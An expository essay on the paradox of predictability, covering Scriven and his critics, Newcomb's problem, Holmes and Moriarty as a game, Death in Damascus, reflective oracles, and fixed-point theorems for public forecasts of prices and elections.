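The subject of a prediction can learn of it even if nobody announces it. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident and may drive more carefully as a result.

Scriven's main argument extends to predictions that the predictor keeps secret. Suppose the agent has all the predictor's data, wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, and can calculate whatever follows from the data before choosing. If the data imply that the agent will go left, the agent works this out, realises that the predictor must be predicting "left", and goes right. So the data can't have implied a true forecast. Scriven concludes that the predictor has no rational way to reach a correct one.

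If this is right, sealing the forecast doesn't help. The conclusion is therefore much stronger than anything the red and green box can show.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that the argument tacitly assumes both that the predictor can finish calculating what the agent will do and that the agent can finish reproducing that calculation. But each calculation includes the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that reproducing a calculation always takes at least one more step than the original. If the agent can perform a million steps, the predictor needs at least a million and one. The agent then needs at least a million and two, which is more than it can perform. Whatever their capacities, at least one of them fails to finish.

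If the agent runs out of time or memory before it learns the forecast, the predictor is right. If the predictor runs out first, it can only guess. Scriven's argument requires both to finish, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think that this is possible. For any predictor there may be an agent powerful enough to escape it, but it doesn't follow that some agent could escape every predictor, because for any agent there may also be a predictor powerful enough to predict it.

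They also consider an agent that can calculate without limit and doesn't choose until it has finished. Such an agent could outlast any limited predictor. But if an agent can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and unless both can finish, the two would calculate forever without the predictor making a forecast or the agent making a choice.

Rummens and Cuypers reply that computing speed is beside the point. They imagine a race in which the predictor revises its forecast, the agent revises its response, and so on until the agent has to act. There are three cases:

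- Both calculate at a finite speed. The result depends on who is faster, but for any predictor we can imagine a faster agent.
- Both are infinitely fast. They switch between 0 and 1 without end, and the predictor never finds a solution.
- Only the predictor is infinitely fast. It wins, but only by waiting until the agent has no time left to react.

A statement made at the last possible instant hardly counts as a prediction, so Rummens and Cuypers require the predictor to commit to its prediction at a fixed time that leaves the agent a definite interval to respond.

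This reply works for the box but doesn't save Scriven's argument. The box receives its forecast from outside and has almost nothing to calculate, so a faster predictor gains nothing. Lewis and Richardson accept that an agent who hears a forecast can defy it, and that every predictor could meet an agent too powerful for it to predict. They deny only that one agent could defy every forecast that it has to work out for itself. They seem to be right about that, and a sealed forecast can succeed if the predictor can calculate more than the agent or, as Scriven allows, has relevant data that the agent doesn't know about.

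### What an embedded predictor cannot know

Ismael argues that Laplace's intelligence couldn't know enough to calculate the future if it were inside the universe. The puzzle about the box depends on the assumption that it could.

In a universe that obeys Newton's laws, a predictor could record everything it can find, near the box and far away, and its records still wouldn't imply what the box will do next, because they don't rule out another object that would exert a force on the box. The predictor also needs to know that nothing else exists, which doesn't follow from any list of objects.

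According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres in a second. A predictor standing beside the box therefore can't observe, before making its forecast, everything that could affect the box before it flashes. Suppose the predictor gives its forecast one second before the flash. A pulse of radiation that is 200,000 kilometres away at that moment can reach the box in time to disturb it, but no trace of the pulse can yet have reached the predictor. A shorter interval shrinks the region from which such a pulse could arrive in time, but the region never disappears as long as the forecast comes before the flash.

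According to Ismael, this removes the conflict with determinism. Under determinism, the *total* state of the universe fixes the future, and no part of the universe has access to the total state. If a predictor inside the universe had that access, it could in effect carry information from the future back to a device built to prevent that future. This would be like the story of a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather.

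The missing information can't be the whole explanation. An onlooker who sees the predictor feed "green" into the box can be practically certain that it will flash red, yet doesn't know the total state of the universe either. Ismael therefore adds a second part to the solution, which she calls interference. Any calculation of the flash from earlier events has to include the forecast, and the forecast changes the answer.

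In *Author Response to Commentaries*, Ismael (2025) distinguishes interference from two more familiar problems. In cases of *ignorance*, there is a fact but something prevents us from knowing it. In cases of *disturbance*, measuring something changes it, as when someone opens a fridge to see whether the light inside is on, but there was still a fact about the light before the door opened. In cases of *interference*, the fact can't be settled independently of the forecast. For example, there is no fact about which colour the box will show until someone feeds it a forecast.

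Interference can also make a forecast easier. A machine can't correctly answer "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?", but any answer it gives to "What are you about to display?" will be correct. Ismael thinks making a decision is like answering the second question. Other people have to predict whether someone will choose to go for a walk, but the person choosing doesn't need evidence about what they will decide, because whichever option they settle on will be their decision.

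### Lucky guesses and the laws of nature

A predictor may not need to know the total state of the universe. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), Dorst argued that the paradox returns if the predictor merely guesses it. Suppose a predictor records a huge number of facts about yesterday, stops looking, and correctly guesses that it has found everything. It then calculates correctly from the true laws and feeds its forecast into a working box.

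The box will flash the colour that was not predicted, so if the calculation was correct and the box worked, the predictor must have been wrong about what happened yesterday or about the laws of nature. Dorst finds it mysterious that a box that will operate tomorrow should stop anybody from guessing correctly today about what happened yesterday. He makes the same objection to solutions that rely on imprecise measurement or limited computing power, because a predictor could still get the right answer by luck.

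Dorst's own solution depends on the *Humean* view of laws of nature, named after David Hume. On this view, laws are an economical summary of everything that happens over the whole history of the universe, and they don't make things happen. Dorst compares them to a melody. A listener may recognise a tune after four notes, but the later notes help determine which tune it is. The forecast and the flash are like later notes. When the box flashes the other colour, that flash helps determine that the laws the predictor used were not the true ones. If the laws instead exist from the start and govern what happens, Dorst sees no explanation of why the predictor has to be wrong about them.

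Ismael defended a similar solution in a 2016 book before she changed her mind. In one chapter, *The Paradox of Predictability*, she argued that people can defy any forecast revealed to them even if the laws are deterministic.

Dorst accepts that the Humean solution works only if there are no facts yet about what the box will do. This rules out the common view that past, present and future events are all equally real, and the alternatives to that view are hard to reconcile with relativity. Dorst also concedes that the paradox doesn't strictly need an explanation beyond the logical one, and argues only that we should prefer a theory that provides one.

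The logical explanation seems to be enough. Yesterday's total state includes the predictor and whatever will lead it to make its forecast, so a correct calculation from that state would have to include both the colour the predictor will announce and the opposite colour that the box will flash. But the predictor announces the colour that its calculation gives for the flash. No colour can meet both requirements, even by luck. The events described can't all occur together, and this doesn't involve tomorrow's box affecting the earlier guess.

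A well-known parallel in mathematics is Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof can be stated using a program that obtains a forecast about itself and then does the opposite. Dorst acknowledges the parallel and that nobody has looked for a deeper reason in Turing's case. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects to the comparison because Turing's question covers unlimited time, while the box acts at a known moment. But Syrakos's own conclusion is even more deflationary, that the paradox shows only that one can't predict something while acting to falsify the prediction. If the predictor announces "green" by pressing a button wired to the red light, the predictor itself switches on the red light.

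For a forecaster, little depends on who is right about the laws. The box has no fixed point on either view.

### What a forecaster can still predict

The forecaster who feeds "green" into the box can also write "red" on a card, seal it in an envelope, and be right, because the sealed forecast takes the public one into account.

The forecaster can also predict the rule the device follows. "The box will flash the opposite of whatever colour it receives" is true and remains true when published, because the box has no input for such a sentence. Scriven considers this reply and observes that the rule becomes less informative as the number of options grows. With two lights, anyone who knows the rule and the forecast knows which light will flash. If a contrary person choosing among ten cards hears "You will take the seven", an onlooker who knows the rule can infer only that the person will take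 one of the other nine.

Unlike the box, a person can understand the general rule and may want to defy that too. Suppose you tell a contrary friend, "You will do the opposite of my next forecast," and then, "You will turn left." Your first statement is true if your friend turns right, and your second is true if your friend turns left, so exactly one will be true, but you can't tell in advance which. Scriven similarly points out that someone with n options can defy at most n − 1 predictors who each name a different option, so two people who predict "left" and "right" can't both be wrong.

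Here the forecaster has to name one act, and the friend chooses deliberately. Letting the forecaster state a probability or the friend toss a coin would change the task.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

A predictor that knows an agent's response function can use it to decide what to reveal, as a version of Newcomb's problem shows. The physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In it, a very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in box A. It puts $1 million in box B if it has predicted that you will take only box B, and leaves B empty if it has predicted that you will take both. You then choose between taking B alone and taking both boxes.

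In the original puzzle you can't see into box B, so the predictor has made a sealed forecast. If the boxes are transparent, the forecast is public. A full box B tells you that the predictor expects you to take only B, and an empty one tells you that it expects you to take both. Four policies are possible:

| Your policy | If B is full | If B is empty | Displays that make the forecast true |
|---|---|---|---|
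| Take only B in any case | Only B: $1,000,000 | Only B: $0 | Full |
| Take both in any case | Both: $1,001,000 | Both: $1,000 | Empty |
| Do what the display predicts | Only B: $1,000,000 | Both: $1,000 | Full or empty |
| Do the opposite | Both: $1,001,000 | Only B: $0 | None |

To predict correctly, the predictor has to work out how you would respond to each display, and then choose one whose prediction you would fulfill. If you do whatever the display predicts, any display would be correct, so the predictor can choose whether you become a millionaire.

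If you do the opposite of what the display predicts, the predictor can't follow its instructions. It is supposed to fill B exactly when you will take only B, but you will take only B exactly when B is empty. Whichever display you see, your choice will make the forecast false, however well the predictor knows you.

A common way to avoid this is to change the rule so that the predictor fills B if and only if you *would* take B alone on seeing it full. The predictor can always apply this rule, because it concerns your response to one particular display. Since you would take both boxes on seeing B full, the predictor leaves B empty. You then defy the display by taking only the empty box, so you get nothing and forgo the $1,000 in box A. The predictor was still right about how you would have responded to a full box.

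The table shows only which displays are true for each policy, so it doesn't depend on whether it is rational to leave $1,000 behind when you can see both boxes are full. Decision theorists disagree about that question.

### Cancelling a movement that a computer has detected

The agents discussed so far had enough time to respond to a forecast. In *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements* (2016), Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues measured how much time people need to change what they are doing. They used the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that builds over roughly the last second before a spontaneous movement.

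The participants played a game against a computer while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brain activity. After a light turned green, they could press a button on the floor with one foot whenever they wanted. They won points if they pressed it while the light was green and lost points if they pressed it after the light turned red.

At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers used recordings from this stage to train a program to recognise the brain activity that came before a press. The program then turned the light red whenever it detected that a press was coming. The participants didn't know this until the researchers later told them and asked them to try to move unpredictably.

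In these stages the red light worked much like a public forecast that the participant was about to press the button, and participants had a reason to make the forecast false. They could often do this even after the readiness potential had begun. But if the light turned red less than about 200 milliseconds before the movement started, they could not avoid starting it, though they could sometimes break it off before the foot had fully pressed the button.

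A cancelled movement has no starting time to measure, so the researchers inferred the 200-millisecond limit from the movements that went ahead, using leg muscle activity to find when each one began. It is also hard to count how many correct predictions the participants defied, because when the light turned red and no movement followed, the participant may have cancelled a press or the program may have raised a false alarm.

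The result gives an approximate length for the interval that Rummens and Cuypers require between a forecast and an act. A person who learns of the forecast half a second before moving their foot can still prove it wrong. With only a tenth of a second left, they can no longer stop the movement from beginning, so a forecast that it will begin is as reliable when they see it as when it is hidden from them.

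## Holmes, Moriarty and announced probabilities

In Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Final Problem" (1893), Sherlock Holmes flees London because Professor Moriarty, the head of a criminal network, wants to kill him. Holmes takes a train to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent. As the train leaves Victoria Station, he sees Moriarty on the platform, and he expects Moriarty to hire a special train and overtake him. Holmes's train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. If both men get out at the same station, Holmes dies. Each must choose a station without knowing the other's choice.

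Holmes gets out at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train race past towards Dover. Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) recounts that he then tells Watson that Moriarty's intelligence has its limits, since deducing what Holmes would deduce would have been a masterstroke. Oskar Morgenstern asked what would have happened if Moriarty had done so.

### Morgenstern's endless chain

Morgenstern used the story in his 1928 book on forecasting and again in a 1935 article on perfect foresight, according to Sakai (2021), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games*. The article attacked a common assumption about economic equilibrium, a state in which everybody's plans fit together. Plans depend on future prices, and future prices depend on what other people will do, so economists often supposed that people in equilibrium foresee everything. Morgenstern objected that such people would be demigods.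 He also argued that the assumption contradicts itself:

1. Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, so he gets out at Canterbury.
2. If Moriarty foresees this, he stops at Canterbury.
3. If Holmes foresees that, he stays on the train to Dover.
4. If Moriarty foresees that too, he goes to Dover, and Holmes is back at the first step.

*Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium*, a post on the economist David Glasner's blog Uneasy Money, reprints Morgenstern's passage on Holmes and Moriarty. Morgenstern wrote that knowledge can never break the chain of guesses between the two men. An arbitrary decision by one of them could, but an opponent with unlimited foresight would foresee that decision too. Adding more people, as in a market, makes the problem worse. Morgenstern concluded that unlimited foresight and equilibrium are incompatible.

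The contradiction arises even without an endless chain. If each man correctly foresees where the other will be, Moriarty goes to the same station as Holmes, while Holmes goes to a different station from Moriarty. No pair of stations satisfies both conditions.

Whether both men can predict correctly depends on what they want. If two friends are trying to meet, each can foresee that the other will get out at Canterbury, and both will be right. Their chain of "he thinks that I think" is just as long, but every step leads to the same station. Morgenstern's example therefore proves less than he claimed. In Glasner's account, Friedrich Hayek replied in 1937 that correct foresight is part of what "equilibrium" means, not a cause of it. On this reading, the train story is a case with no equilibrium, and it leaves open whether markets have one.

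Neither Holmes nor Moriarty announces a forecast. Each has to work out what the other expects, so each man's calculation has to include the other's. Lewis and Richardson's objection to Scriven applies here too, because perhaps at least one of the men can't finish his calculation. Morgenstern remarked that so much thinking might leave both men unable to act.

An announcement would remove that difficulty but not the contradiction. Suppose both men receive a telegram predicting which station Holmes will choose, and each knows that the other has read it. If Moriarty believes it and goes there, Holmes will choose the other station, so the prediction will be false, just as a forecast is when it is fed into Ismael's box.

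### The calculation of 1944

The mathematician John von Neumann published the basis of a solution in 1928, the same year as Morgenstern's book. According to Sakai, the mathematician Eduard Čech told Morgenstern about von Neumann's paper after the 1935 article. Morgenstern and von Neumann got to know each other at Princeton in 1939, and their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) includes the train journey as an example.

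Their solution uses *mixed strategies*, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern first gave each outcome a number for its worth to Moriarty, and assumed that whatever he gains, Holmes loses. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, sets out their figures:

| | Holmes gets out at Dover | Holmes gets out at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
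| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gets 100 if he kills Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes to the Continent, and 0 if Holmes survives but is still in England. These numbers reflect a judgement about how much each outcome matters, and different numbers would give different probabilities.

Let *h* be the probability that Holmes goes to Dover. Moriarty's average payoff is then:

- 100h if he goes to Dover
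- −50h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 150h if he stops at Canterbury

If Moriarty knows h, he will pick the station with the larger payoff, so Holmes wants that payoff to be as small as possible. The first expression rises with h and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. This gives 100h = 100 − 150h, so h = 2/5. Holmes should go to Dover with probability 2/5 and to Canterbury with probability 3/5, and Moriarty then averages 40 at either station.

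Let *m* be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. He averages 100m − 50(1 − m) = 150m − 50 if Holmes goes to Dover, and 100(1 − m) if Holmes gets out at Canterbury. The two averages are equal when m = 3/5, and both are again 40. So Moriarty can guarantee himself an average of 40, and Holmes can keep him from averaging more. Game theorists call this number the *value* of the game.

Holmes dies if both men choose Dover (3/5 × 2/5 = 24 percent) or both choose Canterbury (2/5 × 3/5 = 24 percent), so his total chance of dying is 48 percent. He has a 16 percent chance of reaching the Continent and a 36 percent chance of surviving at Canterbury. The last of these is Doyle's ending and the most likely of the four outcomes.

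In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when the train leaves Victoria. They also mentioned Morgenstern's earlier suggestion that the journey was unnecessary, since the weaker thinker could surrender at the station. Carter objects that this confuses the odds beforehand with the result, in which Holmes is either alive or dead. The phrase may have been a joke, but the objection to the surrender is sound, because a 52 percent chance of living gives Holmes good reason to make the journey.

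### Publishing the odds

Suppose a newspaper prints the probability with which Holmes will go to Dover, and Holmes keeps to it. Moriarty reads the forecast and chooses the better reply.

| Published chance that Holmes goes to Dover | Moriarty's average at Dover | Moriarty's average at Canterbury | His best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | Canterbury |
| 20% | 20 | 70 | Canterbury |
| 40% | 40 | 40 | Either |
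| 50% | 50 | 25 | Dover |
| 100% | 100 | −50 | Dover |

The top and bottom rows amount to publishing Holmes's station, and he dies in both. In the 40 percent row, publication does Holmes no harm, because Moriarty could have averaged 40 without the newspaper. In *Game Theory, Alive*, Karlin and Peres (2015) present the general result as the central theorem about two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player can guarantee the value of the game even if the opponent knows their strategy. Here the strategy means the probabilities, so Holmes can publish a forecast of the odds. If he then draws lots and draws Dover, he still has to hide that result and any forecast of it.

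Publishing the probability leaves Holmes's average payoff unchanged, but his risk of death can still change. If Moriarty reads that Holmes has a 40 percent chance of going to Dover and goes there himself, Holmes dies with probability 40 percent. If Moriarty stops at Canterbury, the risk is 60 percent. Moriarty is indifferent between the two because the higher chance of killing Holmes at Canterbury is offset by a 40 percent chance that Holmes escapes to the Continent.

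Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* compares the solution with a case in which both men toss a fair coin, and treats the solution as an improvement because Holmes's risk of death falls from 50 to 48 percent. By the payoffs, however, Holmes does slightly worse under the solution, since Moriarty averages only 37.5 when both toss coins. But if Moriarty learns that Holmes is using a fair coin, he will exploit it by going straight to Dover, for an average of 50. A Holmes who cared only about survival should use the fair coin anyway, because it keeps his risk of death at 50 percent whatever Moriarty does.

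The guarantee also requires that the two sides have exactly opposed interests. Suppose a tax office publishes an audit rate just high enough to make cheating no better than paying. A taxpayer who reads it neither gains nor loses by cheating, but the office may be worse off if they do. Moriarty can't hurt Holmes in this way, because anything worse for Holmes is better for Moriarty, and no reply gets him more than 40.

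### Why either man would keep to his probabilities

As the tax example suggests, the solution has a weakness: neither man has a positive reason to keep to his own probabilities. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 3/5, Holmes loses 40 on average whether he chooses Dover, Canterbury or any mixture of the two. He might as well get out at Canterbury without drawing lots, as he does in the story. Holmes's probabilities make Moriarty indifferent in the same way.

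Suppose a forecaster announces that Holmes will go to Dover with probability 40 percent and Moriarty with probability 60 percent. If both men believe the forecast, neither has a reason to make it true or false. This is weaker than the fixed point in the city with the bridge and the tunnel, where a forecast of 50 percent led to exactly 50 percent. For Holmes and Moriarty, the response function returns a range of possible responses, and the forecast is only one of them.

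Holmes does have a reason to draw lots if he fears that Moriarty can predict his choice. If he chooses Canterbury for a reason that Moriarty can reconstruct, Moriarty will be waiting there. Drawing lots protects Holmes against an opponent who forecasts better than he does, but it doesn't help against one who has already settled on 60 percent and isn't watching him.

This solution answers Morgenstern only in part. It refutes the claim that foresight and equilibrium are always incompatible in such a contest. Each man can know the other's probabilities, know that the other knows his, and so on without end, and neither has to revise his plan. But Morgenstern was asking about foresight of what people will *do*, and Moriarty can foresee only the probability that Holmes will get out at each station, not where he will get out. If Moriarty could also foresee how the lots would fall, the original contradiction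 would return, so Holmes needs a source of chance that Moriarty can't foresee.

Glasner is more sceptical in Uneasy Money. He accepts that mixed strategies give an equilibrium when the encounter repeats, but says there is none in a single encounter where no mixed strategy is available. He is right about the single encounter, but it doesn't follow that mixed strategies need repetition. Holmes can draw lots once, and the average of 40 describes that draw just as odds describe a single bet. Checking the forecast does require repetition, because one arrival at Dover is compatible with a probability of 40 percent or 90 percent.

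### Penalty kicks

Football supplies the repetitions. A penalty kick travels too fast for the goalkeeper to wait and see where it is going, so kicker and goalkeeper have to choose a side at about the same time, and one wants a goal as much as the other wants to prevent it. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, tested whether professionals randomize as von Neumann's theory requires. The sample was 1,417 kicks from leagues in Spain, England, Italy and elsewhere, according to Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data*, a set of slides for a course on game theory. The slides simplify the scoring rates to two directions:

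| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker shoots right | 93% | 70% |

The method used for the train gives an equilibrium in which the kicker shoots left 38 percent of the time, the goalkeeper goes left 42 percent of the time, and about 80 percent of kicks score. A kicker who keeps to these odds will still score about 80 percent of the time if the goalkeeper knows them, but one who always shoots right will score 70 percent of the time if the goalkeeper knows it.

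The theory makes two predictions that an observer can check from play alone. A player should succeed equally often with each choice, since otherwise the player would do better by using the more successful one more often. And the choices should not depend on earlier ones, since a pattern would help the opponent predict the next. Palacios-Huerta found no detectable difference in success rates between the choices, and found that each player's choices were independent of the ones before. This is good evidence that the players' behaviour fits the equilibrium, but it doesn't show that any of them choose at random, even mentally, because a player may decide for some private reason that opponents can't detect.

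Other professionals do worse. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt examined more than three million pitches in Major League Baseball and 125,000 choices between running and passing in the National Football League. Pitchers appeared to throw too many fastballs, and football teams passed too rarely. In both sports, people switched from their previous choice more often than they would by chance, which made the next choice partly predictable. Kovash and Levitt roughly estimate that correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a year and a football team more than half a game a season.

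The difference may come partly from the task. A pitcher makes dozens of choices in one afternoon with the last few fresh in mind, while a footballer may take penalties weeks apart. If so, people can safely announce their odds when they choose rarely, but are more likely to become predictable when they make many choices in a row.

### Death in Damascus

Moriarty has to predict Holmes's choice while the trains are moving, but in a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, the predictor makes his prediction before the subject begins to think. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death waiting there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

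Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book that lists a city for each person, based on very reliable predictions made weeks before. The man will die only if he is in the listed city, and nothing he does now can change the sealed forecast.

Yet the man's decision is evidence of which city is in the book. Suppose the book is right 90 percent of the time, whichever city a person chooses. If he decides to go to Aleppo, he should think there is a 90 percent chance that Death will be there and only a 10 percent chance that Death will be in Damascus, so Damascus looks far safer. But if he changes his mind and decides to stay in Damascus, the probabilities reverse and Aleppo looks safer.

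The man in Damascus can infer the forecast from his own decision, without the predictor's data and the great deal of calculation that Scriven's agent needed to discover a sealed one. But he can't benefit from this information, because acting on it makes it out of date.

The instability arises for *causal decision theory*, under which an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a further condition from work by James Joyce and Gibbard. An act is *ratifiable* if it still has the best expected effects after the agent takes into account the evidence that they are performing it. Neither going to Aleppo nor going to Damascus meets this condition.

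Tossing a fair coin can pass. Suppose the predictions in the book account for the man's decision to toss a coin, but not for how it lands. Each city is then equally likely to be in the book, and his chance of survival is 50 percent instead of 10. If the coin comes up "Aleppo", he has no reason to switch, because the result is no evidence of which city is in the book. He has no reason to obey the coin either, which is the same weakness as in Holmes's case. If the predictions also account for how the coin lands, tossing it doesn't help him.

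### Oracles that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues ask whether perfect reasoners could predict one another if they were ordinary parts of the same world. They start with Matching Pennies, a simpler version of the train game. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

Suppose both players are deterministic computer programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. Morgenstern's contradiction would follow if each could predict the other, and if each tries to do so by running the other's program, neither ever finishes. Game theory normally avoids this problem by assuming that players can use mixed strategies, but this treats players as special objects outside the computable world.

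The proposed remedy is a *reflective oracle*. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's question in one step. A reflective oracle takes a program and a number p, and reports whether the program's probability of printing 1 is above or below p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may give either answer at random.

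The exception prevents contradiction. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above or below one half, then print 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if the answer is "below". This is a version of the device that makes any definite forecast wrong. If the oracle always answered "above", the program would always print 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering "below" fails in the same way. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, so the exception permits either answer.

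Like Holmes's published odds, the oracle's answer concerns the probability before the random choice. It does not predict what the program will print on a particular run. In fact, anyone who sees the answer "above" can be sure that the program is about to print 0.

To choose between two acts, an agent writes a test program whose chance of printing 1 is above one half if the second act has the higher expected payoff, and below one half if the first does. It consults the oracle about that program and acts on the answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle's answers therefore determine which one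 the agents play.

Holmes and Moriarty could both be such agents. Suppose the oracle told Holmes "Dover" half the time. Moriarty would then do better at Dover, so the oracle would have to tell Moriarty "Dover" every time. Holmes would then do better at Canterbury, so the oracle would have to tell Holmes "Canterbury" every time, which contradicts the assumption. The only consistent odds are "Dover" 40 percent of the time for Holmes and 60 percent for Moriarty. At those odds, each man would do equally well at Dover or Canterbury, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

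This gives a different account of what determines the probabilities. Holmes still has no preference between the stations, but he doesn't need one, because the probabilities come from the requirement that the oracle be right about everyone, including those who consult it.

The proof that reflective oracles exist uses a fixed-point theorem and does not give a program for computing one. Fallenstein and colleagues show that, for a limited set of questions, any method of finding Nash equilibria will also find suitable odds for the oracle's answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to players who know neither the game nor their opponents' strategies, only the classes from which both come. It proves that some strategies for such players approach a Nash equilibrium to within any chosen margin. These strategies are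 *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. In general, no one watching the program can tell when it has settled, so a forecaster with a deadline might publish a wrong guess.

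## Public forecasts that stay true after publication

A forecaster who announces Holmes's station has only two to choose from, and both will be wrong. A forecaster of prices or vote shares has more options, since these can take any value in a range. Grunberg and Modigliani used this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) to answer Morgenstern. They proved that at least one public forecast is correct if the response function R is continuous and the quantity stays within bounds. Herbert Simon proved a similar result for elections in the same year, and both proofs allow for people reacting to the forecast.

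### A crop price that depends on its forecast

Farmers decide in spring how much to plant, and they plant more if they expect a high price. A large harvest then pushes the price down. Suppose that

price = 10 − 0.5 × the price farmers expect

and that farmers expect 8 this year. The price will be 6, so a sealed forecast of 6 is correct. But if the forecaster publishes 6 and every farmer believes it, they plant less than they would have for a price of 8, and the price turns out to be 7. Publishing 7 would have given 6.5, and publishing 6.5 would have given 6.75.

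The forecaster needs a number p that equals 10 − 0.5p. The answer is 20/3, or about 6.67. Farmers who believe this forecast will plant just enough to make it true.

Farmers may not believe the forecast completely. Suppose they give the forecast, p, and their old expectation of 8 equal weight. They then expect a price of 0.5p + 4, so the actual price is 10 − 0.5(0.5p + 4) = 8 − 0.25p. The correct public forecast, where p equals the actual price, is now 6.4.

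### Why some forecast has to be right

In this market the price always lies between 0 and 10. For any forecast p in that range, R(p) − p is the amount by which the price would exceed the forecast. If the forecaster publishes 0, the price is 10 and the difference is +10; if the forecaster publishes 10, the price is 5 and the difference is −5. The difference changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 10, so it must be zero for some forecast in between, and that forecast is correct.

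The same argument works for any continuous R whose values stay between *a* and *b*. R(a) − a can't be negative, because R is never below *a*, and R(b) − b can't be positive, because R is never above *b*. Since R(x) − x is continuous, it must equal zero for some x from *a* to *b*, and a forecast of that x stays true after publication.

A forecaster who knows R can also use this argument to find the forecast. Publishing 5 would lead to 7.5, which is above the forecast, and publishing 7.5 would lead to 6.25, which is below it, so the correct forecast lies between 5 and 7.5. Repeatedly halving the interval in the same way narrows it toward 6.67.

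Forecasting several quantities at once is harder. If farmers can grow either wheat or barley, a change to the barley forecast also moves the wheat price, so you can no longer find the answer by looking for a single change of sign. Grunberg and Modigliani instead used a theorem of the mathematician Luitzen Brouwer. It applies to any closed, bounded region that contains the straight line between any two of its points, such as a rectangle with its edges. Any continuous rule that sends each point of such a region to a point in the same region sends at least one point to itself. For example, if you spread a map of a city on the ground in that city, some point on the map lies directly above the place it represents. A pair of forecasts for wheat and barley is a point in a rectangle, and R sends it to the pair of prices that follows.

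In the crop market, Morgenstern's endless chain of corrections leads to the right answer, although the proof does not require the forecaster to go through it. Starting from the old expectation of 8, corrections of −2, +1, −0.5, +0.25 and so on bring the total to 6.67. In the RAND Corporation paper *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, Rochberg (1967) suggested that such sums could often represent an infinite hierarchy of reactions to a prediction.

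The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to depend on such a chain, in which the forecaster publishes a series of false forecasts, adjusting each for the reaction to the last, and eventually reaches one that comes true. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it. Their theorem concerns a single forecast that is correct when the forecaster publishes it, and such a forecast can exist even if the chain never settles. Suppose the price is 15 minus 1.5 times the expected price, but never below zero. Starting from a forecast of 5, the chain runs 7.5, 3.75, 9.4, 0.9, 13.6, and then alternates between 0 and 15 forever. A forecast of 6 is still correct, because 15 − 1.5 × 6 = 6.

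### Bandwagon and underdog voters

Simon considered two ways voters might react to a poll. *Bandwagon* voters move towards the candidate the poll shows ahead, and *underdog* voters move towards the one behind. A vote share is always between 0 and 100 percent, so it always meets the boundedness requirement.

Suppose candidate A would get 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If underdog voters predominate, each point by which a published forecast puts A above 50 might lower A's share by 1.5 points. Publishing 52 then lowers A's share to 49 percent, so A loses an election that A would have won if the forecast had stayed sealed. Publishing 50.8 lowers A's share by 1.2 points, to 50.8 percent, so that forecast is correct. If bandwagon voters predominate and each point above 50 raises A's share by half a point, publishing 52 gives 53 percent, and the correct public forecast is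 54.

### Reactions that jump

In both elections the result changes gradually with the forecast. Suppose instead that 47 percent of voters are committed to A, 43 percent are committed to B, and the other 10 percent vote for whoever the forecast shows behind. If the forecast for A is above 50 percent, A gets 47 percent. If it is below 50, A gets 57. If it is exactly 50, the 10 percent split evenly and A gets 52. No forecast is correct, because R(p) − p jumps from positive to negative without ever equaling zero.

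If the same 10 percent vote for whoever is ahead, R still jumps at 50, but now two forecasts for A are correct: 57 percent, with which A wins, and 47 percent, with which A loses. The jump doesn't prevent a correct forecast because R(p) − p has to go from positive to negative, and an upward jump can't take it past zero in that direction. Continuity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a correct forecast to exist, as Grunberg and Modigliani acknowledged. A forecaster who favours one candidate could help that candidate win by choosing which of the two correct forecasts to publish.

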